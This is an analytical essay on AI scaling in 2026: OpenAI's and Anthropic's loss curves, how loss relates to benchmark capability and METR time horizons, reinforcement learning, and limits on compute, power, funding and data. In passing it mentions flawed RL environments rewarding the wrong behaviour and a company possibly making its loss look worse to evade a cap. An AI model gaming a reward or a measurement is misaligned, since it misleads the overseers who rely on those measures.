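The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had a backlog of unused improvements. gw starts from the widespread belief that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Ordinary improvements and computing power kept accumulating during that time, but OpenAI couldn't use them in a successful large run. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, it finished a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI then used its spare computing power for a series of larger runs, and estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. That was enough time for these runs,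 especially if they overlapped, because outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

gw doesn't claim to have proved any of it, but calls it the default explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The loss figures fit it rather well. Had the loss continued to fall by 0.073 a year after GPT-4, it would have reached about 0.65 by November 2026. The internal model's 0.732 is still well above that. This is a crude comparison, since it takes its pace from just two models and since loss normally falls more slowly as it nears its floor. Still, it shows that a company recovering from a long stall could produce a drop of this size without any unprecedented rate of research.

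But a backlog should run out, and there is no sign of that yet. The internal model's loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in the same month. At METR's faster rate, that gap is more than two months of progress.

### Could the measurement be at fault?

Part of the curve's shape could come from a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 3% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss about 3% higher, because each token would contain more to predict. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.909 would then correspond to 0.937 with the new tokenizer, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be an improvement of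 0.033 instead of 0.005.

The 3% is hypothetical, but a change that small could make steady progress look flat. The switch to GPT-4o's tokenizer couldn't explain the 2026 drop in loss, which came long afterward. A later switch could explain it only if the new tokenizer split the same code into about 17% more tokens. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the loss per byte of code, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

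Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised a more serious objection. OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. Replacing some of the prose in the training data with code will lower the loss on code even if the model and the compute stay the same, while the loss on prose might not improve at all. The timing makes this plausible, because the steep fall begins with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but accepts that it could be, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

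In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on question-answering tests rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. On those tests, better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If data matters that much in larger models too, a change in the mix of training text could move OpenAI's curve considerably.

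The best available check on Ord's objection comes from open-weight models, which anyone can test on any text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He used three datasets each of code, web text and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the losses so that they didn't depend on the tokenizer. The results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly. His estimate of how much models improve at a fixed loss, the main subject of his study, also changed little with the kind of text he used. He concludes that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

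That makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve is an illusion, since models that predict code well generally predict prose well too. It is weaker evidence about the size of the fall. If every developer had shifted towards code in the same way, loss on code could have fallen twice as fast as loss on prose, and the two would still correlate perfectly. OpenAI may also have changed its training data more than the developers of open models did. Only OpenAI can test this directly, by running the same 13 base models on ordinary prose.

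### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic answered with a loss curve of its own. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published it together with an argument against relying on loss alone to set limits. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the first-named author of the 2020 scaling laws. These are the values that 机器之心 reports:

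| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
| August 2026 | Internal model | 0.238 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| September 2026 | Internal model | 0.231 |
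| Autumn 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.225 |

Anthropic's reported losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that its models predict text three times as well, because each company tests on its own code and some codebases are more repetitive than others. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that the companies also use different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Units alone could explain a gap of this size. If a token of code averages three and a half characters, a loss of 0.9 per token is about 0.26 per character.

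We can still compare the shapes of the two curves. Anthropic's loss also stayed flat for a while, across three versions of Sonnet, and has also fallen faster in 2026. To measure the two accelerations, we use March 2023, April 2026 and November 2026 for both companies, with the internal models as the last point. Anthropic's loss fell about twice as fast in the final seven months as in the three years before, while OpenAI's fell about nine times as fast. These ratios don't depend on the units.

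If a general acceleration of AI research were the main cause, the two companies would probably have sped up by more similar amounts. The difference suggests that much of OpenAI's break is specific to OpenAI, as gw's explanation implies, though Anthropic's smaller break could reflect something that affected both companies. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only three points per company and Anthropic's loss would respond less to the same improvement if it were already closer to its floor. Google, the other leading developer, has not published a comparable curve.

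### Why this doesn't test the scaling law

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation of what his title says, and as far as the loss itself goes he is right. But he would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis in place of the date. Only that chart could show whether a scaling law holds, because time enters the law only through the growth of resources:

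$$L(t) = E + k\,C_{\text{eff}}(t)^{-\gamma}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss on the test text, $C_{\text{eff}}(t)$ is the effective compute behind the model released at time $t$, and $k$ and $\gamma$ are constants. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the curve gradually flattens. The curve can steepen, as OpenAI's did, if the company suddenly uses much more compute, its methods improve faster, or its training data becomes more like the test. None of these requires the law to change. The curve can also stop falling for a while, either because the law has failed or because the company stopped training larger models.

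We can't say how much effective compute the 2026 drop in loss represents without knowing the floor. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.178, as in the corrected Chinchilla fit, though that value comes from general text, not code. If the floor for OpenAI's test code is 0.4, the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra took about five times the effective compute. With a floor of 0.5 it took nine times as much, and with a floor of 0.6, 26 times. On the same assumptions, effective compute grew only 1.3 to 1.6 times in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. For growth to be that small, OpenAI must have been releasing smaller models than it could have trained, failing to train larger ones, or getting higher losses than the scaling law predicts. Only the last would contradict the law.

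To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know each base model's compute, size, amount of training text and training end date. They would also need to know how the share of code in the training data changed, and the losses per byte on several kinds of text. Kaplan, who attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The companies presumably make such forecasts from small runs before committing to a large one. If OpenAI published the losses it had predicted for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, anyone could compare them with 0.876 and 0.783 and see whether the law had held.

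## Does lower loss still bring more capability, and how much comes from later training?

Even if a scaling law held perfectly, a company could use it to forecast only how well its next model will predict text, while customers pay for what the model can do. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3's base model, but o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 because of the training OpenAI gave it after pretraining. The case for ever larger pretraining runs therefore depends on how much recent progress came from lower loss rather than later training.

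### Why loss and usefulness can part company

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little effect on whether the work succeeds. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a new model gives the right step a probability of 50% where the old one gave it 1%. The new model will often complete arguments that the old one rarely completed, but its average loss falls by only $\ln(50)/1000$, or about 0.004 nats. A fall ten times as large could come entirely from other tokens, without making the model any better at those arguments.

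Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly raise a model's success rate on long tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of its jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A much larger improvement, from 80% to 90% per step, would still leave it failing almost every time. This fits the GPT-4.5 team's finding, reported by Weights & Biases, that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

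The way a test is scored matters too. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) studied multiple-choice tests, on which a model succeeds if it gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. If its probability for the right option rises from 30% to 40% while its probability for a wrong option rises from 25% to 45%, its answer changes from right to wrong even though its loss on the right answer has fallen. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on how a model divides the remaining probability among wrong options, which helps explain why it follows a smoother curve than test scores do. Averaging also makes the loss curve smoother. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* describes sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual examples that the average curve hides.

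A model can also have a very high loss and still be useful. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's practical worry that if developers agreed on a limit for loss, a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

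Loss is still a reasonable guide to capability when models have had similar later training. Raschka is fascinated by how well it still tracks the performance people perceive in real use.

### Two yardsticks and their faults

To measure how much capability a drop in loss brings, we need a scale for capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For indices of this kind Epoch AI uses a formula from educational testing:

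$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $P$ is the model's chance of answering correctly, $\theta$ is its ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the test and $a$ is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A fitting procedure finds the values of $\theta$, $b$ and $a$ that best match all the known scores. This lets us compare two models even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

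The index is imprecise for any single model. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so that range covers five months of progress. A deeper fault is that equal steps on the scale may not be equal improvements. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) finds this fault in every measure of AI ability. Nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160, so a claim that progress has doubled depends partly on the choice of scale.

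METR's time horizon uses units that are easier to grasp. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In the usual fit, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

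$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A long horizon doesn't imply reliability. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

The main weakness of METR's estimates is the choice of tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, which made it hard to compare models that could do nearly all of them. It has since added longer tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that people still share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the workforce. Real jobs often don't have clearly stated tasks or an automatic way to check the result.

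### Near-equal loss, very different models

Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with scores on Anthropic's own capability index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures. The third column marks reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Loss of base model | Reasoning model | Capability index |
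|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | No | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | No | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | Yes | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | Yes | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on Epoch AI's capability scale, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that OpenAI took existing base models and trained them further, with reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and with examples of high-quality work.

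The table also contains evidence that lower loss helps. GPT-4.5 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. But OpenAI had nine more months to improve its other post-training before it released GPT-4.5, so lower loss may not account for all ten points. OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's later training, which would have shown whether the two gains add up.

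Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed a similar pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 between June 2024 and February 2025 with nearly the same loss. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's curve that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

### Progress at a fixed loss

A handful of pairs can't establish how the credit divides in general. In November 2026 Ivanov used his 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate it, by fitting a linear formula:

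$$\text{ECI} = a - bL + ct$$

$L$ is the loss of the base model and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient $c$ is therefore the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict text equally well. It is estimated at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

Ivanov then used Epoch AI's method to estimate how fast the best open-weight models had improved overall since reasoning models appeared. The estimate was 13.3 points a year (90% range: 11.6 to 14.9), so progress at a fixed loss made up 52% of the total (range: 35% to 75%). If the same held everywhere, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

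The other half may not all come from lower loss, because the formula doesn't cleanly separate the causes. The date stands in for everything apart from loss that improved over the 18 months, including reinforcement learning, longer thinking and training aimed at the tests themselves. The loss term also picks up the effects of whatever tends to accompany a better base model, such as a bigger budget for later training. The formula adds the two effects, whereas a better base model might make later training more productive. Nineteen models are too few to separate these effects. Ivanov's simple variations barely changed the result. Restricting the sample to a single developer changed it more, though 52% stayed within the error bars. He also left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it didn't fit on his machine.

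Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models, and there are good reasons to doubt it. It's also unclear whether the yearly gain or the share of progress should carry over. If closed models also gain 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, that is 42% of the 16.6 points a year by which the overall frontier advances. If the 52% share carries over instead, they gain 8.6 points a year. The step from GPT-4o to o3 was far faster than either, at 22 points in 11 months, but it included the invention of reasoning models, and every model in Ivanov's sample was already a reasoning model. Developers of open models can also improve at a fixed loss by training on the answers of stronger closed models, which the leader can't do. Ivanov also points out that a company facing a cap on loss would put much more effort into everything else.

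Still, the study makes it hard to argue that capability in open models comes entirely from lower pretraining loss or entirely from later training. Later training matters a lot, but the top of the range for its share is well below 100%.

### How gains grow with reinforcement learning and thinking time

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the reasoning behind successful attempts more likely. The model learns only if some attempts succeed. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 47%. If it solves the problem in 0.01% of attempts, the chance is under 1%, and the computing power is mostly wasted. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore let it learn from problems it almost never solved before. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as giving the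 model knowledge and post-training as letting it use that knowledge.

OpenAI (2025) found that more compute improved o3's performance, as it does in pretraining. The company used ten times as much compute as before for each of reinforcement learning and reasoning at inference time, and still saw clear gains. Its earlier charts for o1 showed scores on a mathematics competition rising fairly steadily with the logarithm of each kind of compute. Each equal gain in score therefore required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor, as in pretraining. But scores can't exceed 100%, so these curves can't be extended far without switching to harder tests.

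Besides compute, reinforcement learning needs tasks with reliable grading, and a flawed task rewards the wrong behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these training environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Thinking time works differently because developers can add it without any further training. The simplest way is to make repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

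$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Ten attempts raise a 10% chance of success to 65%, but they raise a 0.1% chance only to 1%. The extra attempts help only if something can identify the right answer, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker. Reasoning models more often use the time for one long attempt, in which they can detect mistakes and change approach. This also makes errors compound less in long tasks.

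A company pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for thinking on every answer. If scores had risen only because models thought ten times longer, the gains would be expensive to sell. In OpenAI's comparison, o3 did better than o1 at the same cost and delay, which is evidence against this. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the same about most recent progress. A reader of the essay proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does.

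### A one-time catch-up?

Some forecasters argue that reinforcement learning sped up progress mainly because it started from almost nothing. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can spend ten times as much on it and raise the whole budget by only 9%. Once it takes up half, another tenfold increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. Going from 1% to half takes roughly two tenfold increases relative to pretraining. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total spending, and progress should slow. Forecasters who made this argument in 2025 and early 2026 expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. On one estimate, the rapid growth in reinforcement learning would leave the long-run trend less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

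The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The doubling time had been about seven months measured from 2019, and about four months measured from 2024. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, and METR changed its tasks in between, so the exact rate is uncertain, but neither rate looks like a return to seven months.

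In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. This is stronger evidence against a one-time jump than against a catch-up spread over several years, because such a catch-up would also produce faster improvement while it lasted.

The recent data also can't rule out shrinking returns to reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in early 2026 and could have kept time horizons doubling anyway. Automated research may have hidden such a decline too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March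 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the faster progress to reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find. A company would see the same thing during a catch-up.

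So the forecast of an early slowdown is doing badly, but the reasoning behind it could still be right about reinforcement learning alone. Repeating Ivanov's fit separately for models released in different years would test this. If the catch-up is ending, the yearly gain at a fixed loss should shrink.

### What the sceptical evidence counts against

The clearest evidence against scaling itself would be a model that was no more capable than its predecessor despite having much more effective compute and equally good later training. Sceptics usually cite other kinds of examples.

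The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that size has become a poor guide to performance, because small new models often beat much larger old ones. In one of Hooker's examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model from 2023. Falcon had about 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute.

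More text doesn't fully explain the result either. The original Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.88 for Falcon and 1.95 for the small Llama, so Falcon should have been slightly ahead if the data and methods were equally good. Better data and training must have made up the difference. The example is therefore strong evidence against using parameter count to measure progress, and weaker evidence against using raw compute. It isn't evidence against using effective compute, which includes such improvements. It also doesn't show that size had stopped helping, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was better than the small one.

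One of the four measures in Epoch AI's analysis, an index based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML V2 tests whether models can write code for unusual machine-learning problems. They get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers haven't concentrated on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace. But if the result is right, it weakens the claim that reinforcement learning speeds up progress everywhere. Scores on the index still rose steadily, so the result isn't evidence that scaling has stopped.

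METR's newest tasks show the same pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where nobody can grade the result quickly, as in choosing a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models do worse on these tasks than on easily scored ones, and are perhaps improving more slowly.

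The economist Joshua Gans accepts that scale raises average quality but argues that unpredictable errors remain. In his model, as summarised by Econlib, an AI system knows certain points in a landscape of knowledge and guesses between them. Scale adds points and shrinks the gaps. But users run into large gaps more often than the average gap size suggests, just as passengers who reach a bus stop at random are more likely to arrive during a long interval between buses than a short one. If the points lie at random along a line, the gap around a randomly chosen question is on average twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the number of points halves both lengths, so the ratio stays at two.

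In Gans's model, scaling keeps working, but a buyer can't tell from a good average whether the system will get a particular contract clause right. A company that has to check every answer may gain little from a better average until errors become rare enough for it to stop checking. The argument is therefore mainly about how much a real improvement is worth to customers.

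## How long can compute, data and efficiency keep growing?

Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much effective compute, however low the loss already is. Effective compute must therefore grow exponentially to keep halving the reducible loss at regular intervals. If each year compute grows fivefold and better methods make each operation three times as productive, a halving takes about 17 months. If compute only doubles each year and methods don't improve, a halving takes more than five and a half years.

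Published estimates imply that most inputs will reach their nearest limits between 2027 and the early 2030s. Many of these estimates come from Bengio and colleagues and from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong.

| Input | Recent growth | Nearest limit | When it may bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compute of the largest runs, 5× a year | Manufacturing capacity | After 2030 |
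| Electric power | Power for leading runs, about 2.5× a year | About 10 gigawatts for one US run | Around 2030 |
| Money | From about 0.5 billion dollars a run to 1–10 billion | What revenue can support | 2029 to 2031 |
| Text | 2.5× a year | 200–240 trillion distinct tokens | 2027, or late 2028 with repetition |
| Efficiency | 2–6× a year | None identified | Disputed, especially after 2030 |

### Chips and power

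A chip factory takes three to five years to build, and shortages of components sometimes delay production. A single AI company can still increase its compute faster than total supply grows by taking a larger share of the chips. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that one company might own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. On that basis, a developer could train a model in 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, while the current trend requires only 10,000 times. That tenfold margin equals only 17 months of growth at fivefold a year.

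Power is a tighter constraint. If power use keeps growing at the current rate, the largest training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of American homes. OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre would use about 1.2 gigawatts, and Meta's in Louisiana should exceed 2. Bengio and colleagues expect the American build-out, with data centres linked across regions, to support runs of around 10 gigawatts, enough for only the lower half of that range.

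Better chips reduce the power a training run needs. Nesov estimates that GPT-4 trained on about 20 megawatts and that the leading models of 2026 trained on about 300. He expects 11 gigawatts for a model released in 2031. In his figures, power rises 37-fold from 2026 to 2031 but compute rises about 170-fold, because later chips perform four to five times as many operations per watt.

### When the money levels off

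Around the start of 2026, Nesov argued that training compute could still grow to 100 to 400 times that of the best models then in use, and that funding would level off between 2029 and 2031. Training compute grew roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Nesov starts from what a very successful company could afford. A 5-gigawatt training system costs at least 50 billion dollars a year. If serving customers takes as much computing as training, the company needs about 100 billion dollars a year. Compute has grown so quickly since 2022 partly because companies started from small budgets, and no company can keep multiplying a budget of 100 billion dollars. After that, compute grows little faster than chips improve, unless AI becomes capable enough to lift the usual limits on revenue. Nesov thinks a collapse in investment might lower the ceiling by a factor of three, which is only about a year's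 growth by his figures.

The spending plans of late 2026 are large enough for this scenario. Anthropic has promised to buy between $475 billion and $750 billion of computing, which would come to $68 billion to $150 billion a year over five to seven years. Nesov thought revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion a year would cover a smaller version, with 2 to 4 gigawatts for training. According to its prospectus, Anthropic's revenue was already running at about $33 billion a year.

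However, these sums don't show how large any single model will be. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, while Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in half a year on research and future models. Most of Anthropic's spending must have gone on experiments, smaller models and post-training. A company could therefore make its largest run several times larger without raising its budget by doing fewer experiments.

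On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that the final training runs for most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some models that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

Nesov had estimated that the leading models of 2026 used $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations. In a reply to backslashN, he pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He now assumes about $3 \times 10^{26}$ for Fable 5, and has cut his guess for the next, larger model from $6 \times 10^{27}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{27}$.

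The disclosure weakens the claim that compute has recently grown fivefold a year, at least for individual models. GPT-4 reportedly took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations in early 2023. If Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$, the increase was about 14-fold in a little over three years, or 2.3-fold a year. This compares models from two different companies, and both figures are outside estimates.

It also affects how much room is left for growth. Nesov's ceiling for 2031 is $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, more than 700 times his new figure for Fable 5. But that ceiling assumed that developers would train with 8-bit numbers, and he now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process. Nvidia's Rubin chips process 8-bit numbers 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. If later chips are similar and developers stay with 16 bits, the ceiling falls to about $5 \times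 10^{28}$, or 170 times Fable 5. The estimate of 100 to 400 still holds, but only because the large corrections to the ceiling and to Fable 5's figure roughly cancel.

### How much text is left

Text is the input closest to running out. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Developers have already trained on more tokens than that, though the comparison depends on what counts as high quality. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that the open models Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both released in spring 2025, trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Nesov assumes that a developer could assemble up to 200 trillion distinct tokens, perhaps half of them text.

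At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, training sets would grow from 40 trillion tokens to that limit by early 2027. Newer, sparse models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so they get more out of each operation but need more text. If one parameter in 32 is active, the best ratio is about 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. A run of $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations would then need 400 trillion tokens.

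Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Slowdown After 2028* cites experiments in which training on a text five times was nearly as good as training once on five times as much text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Five repetitions would move the date from early 2027 to late 2028.

The laws of 2020 and 2022 can't describe this, because they assume that every token is new. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, accordingly files both under unlimited data and treats limited data as a separate case. Bryant and Liu separate the number of distinct examples, $D$, from the total number a model sees, $T$, which counts repetitions:

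$$L = \frac{E + L_0 h}{1 + h} \quad\text{with}\quad h = a N^{-\alpha} + b\,T^{-\beta} + c\,N^{\gamma} D^{-\delta}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and $N$ is the number of parameters. The first term of $h$ is the penalty for a model that is too small, the second for too little training, and the third for overfitting, which is when a model memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common. Repeating data raises $T$ and so shrinks the second term, but only new data or a smaller model can shrink the third.

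With a fixed stock of text there is therefore a best model size, and beyond it a larger model does worse however long it trains. Bryant and Liu saw this when they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. With 60,000 distinct images, the best network had about 250,000 parameters. If a developer has unlimited compute and always picks the best size, the second term disappears, and balancing the other two gives

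$$L - E \propto D^{-\alpha\delta/(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

when the loss is close to its floor. So even unlimited compute leaves a power law in distinct data. The formula can also allocate a budget between the two. When data is free, it gives the Chinchilla recipe, and as data becomes more expensive, it recommends buying less and repeating it more.

Nesov uses a rougher rule that splits any shortage of text equally between more repetition and a larger model. A run of $10^{29}$ operations would ideally use 2,000 trillion tokens, ten times what he thinks is available. The developer would instead train a model about three times larger than the ideal and go through the text about three times. Repetition still works well at that level, so scarce text would make such a run less efficient but not pointless.

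### Making more data

Far more data exists in forms other than text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video could supply $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ tokens, 100 to 1,000 times their figure for high-quality text. But a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and developers need better ways to extract what is useful.

Developers can also have models write training data. This works best where a program can check the result. A model proposes many solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, and developers keep only the correct ones for training. Where nobody can easily check the answers, as in creative writing or strategic planning, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next, a failure known as model collapse. Some researchers hope to train separate models as checkers, but that remains largely theoretical.

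Patel and Han see synthetic data as the crucial unknown. If pretraining has improved because of better data, and synthetic data can't extend the supply, that source of improvement will stall, because people can filter a fixed internet only so many times. They stress that they have no particular reason to expect this. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model must repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger, messier collection.

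### Scaling as a series of efficiency doublings

When budgets stop growing, progress depends on getting more from each dollar and each watt. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, builds a theory of scaling on this point. Lu distinguishes logical compute, the work a model would require in a plain reference version, from the physical resources that carry it out:

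$$P\,T = \frac{C_{\text{logical}}}{E_{\text{logical}}}$$

Here $P$ is power and $T$ is time, so the left side is the energy used, and $E_{\text{logical}}$ is the logical compute per joule. Faster chips, less precise arithmetic, sparse designs and better software all raise $E_{\text{logical}}$. They don't change the scaling law, but reaching a given point on the curve takes less energy.

Suppose that efficiency doubles $\beta$ times a year while the physical budget stays constant. Lu adds up all the compute delivered over $t$ years and puts the total into the scaling law. The share of the original reducible loss that remains is

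$$X(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\beta t} - 1}{\beta \ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the exponent of the law. With the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.178, ten years without any doublings leave 65% of the reducible loss. A doubling every two years leaves 45%, and one every 16 months, an older estimate for image recognition, leaves 35%.

The formula overstates progress because it counts ten years of computing as though it could all go into a single model, whereas developers keep starting new ones. If every run has the same budget, compute per run grows only as $2^{\beta t}$. Ten years without efficiency doublings then bring no improvement, and a doubling every two years leaves 54%. This strengthens Lu's conclusion for a world in which budgets have levelled off. Until then, "required" is too strong, because a company that spends five times as much each year can make progress without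 better efficiency.

Lu compares the doublings to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The chip industry used Moore's law as a shared target as much as a forecast, but AI has no agreed rate of doubling. One measure Lu cites, the price of answering questions at the level of GPT-3.5, fell 280-fold in two years, or about four doublings a year. This measure doesn't cover the price of training a better model.

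### How fast is efficiency improving?

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of two to six. This is the standard estimate. They fitted a scaling law to models released in that period, treating each year of research as if it multiplied the size of every model and training set by a fixed factor.

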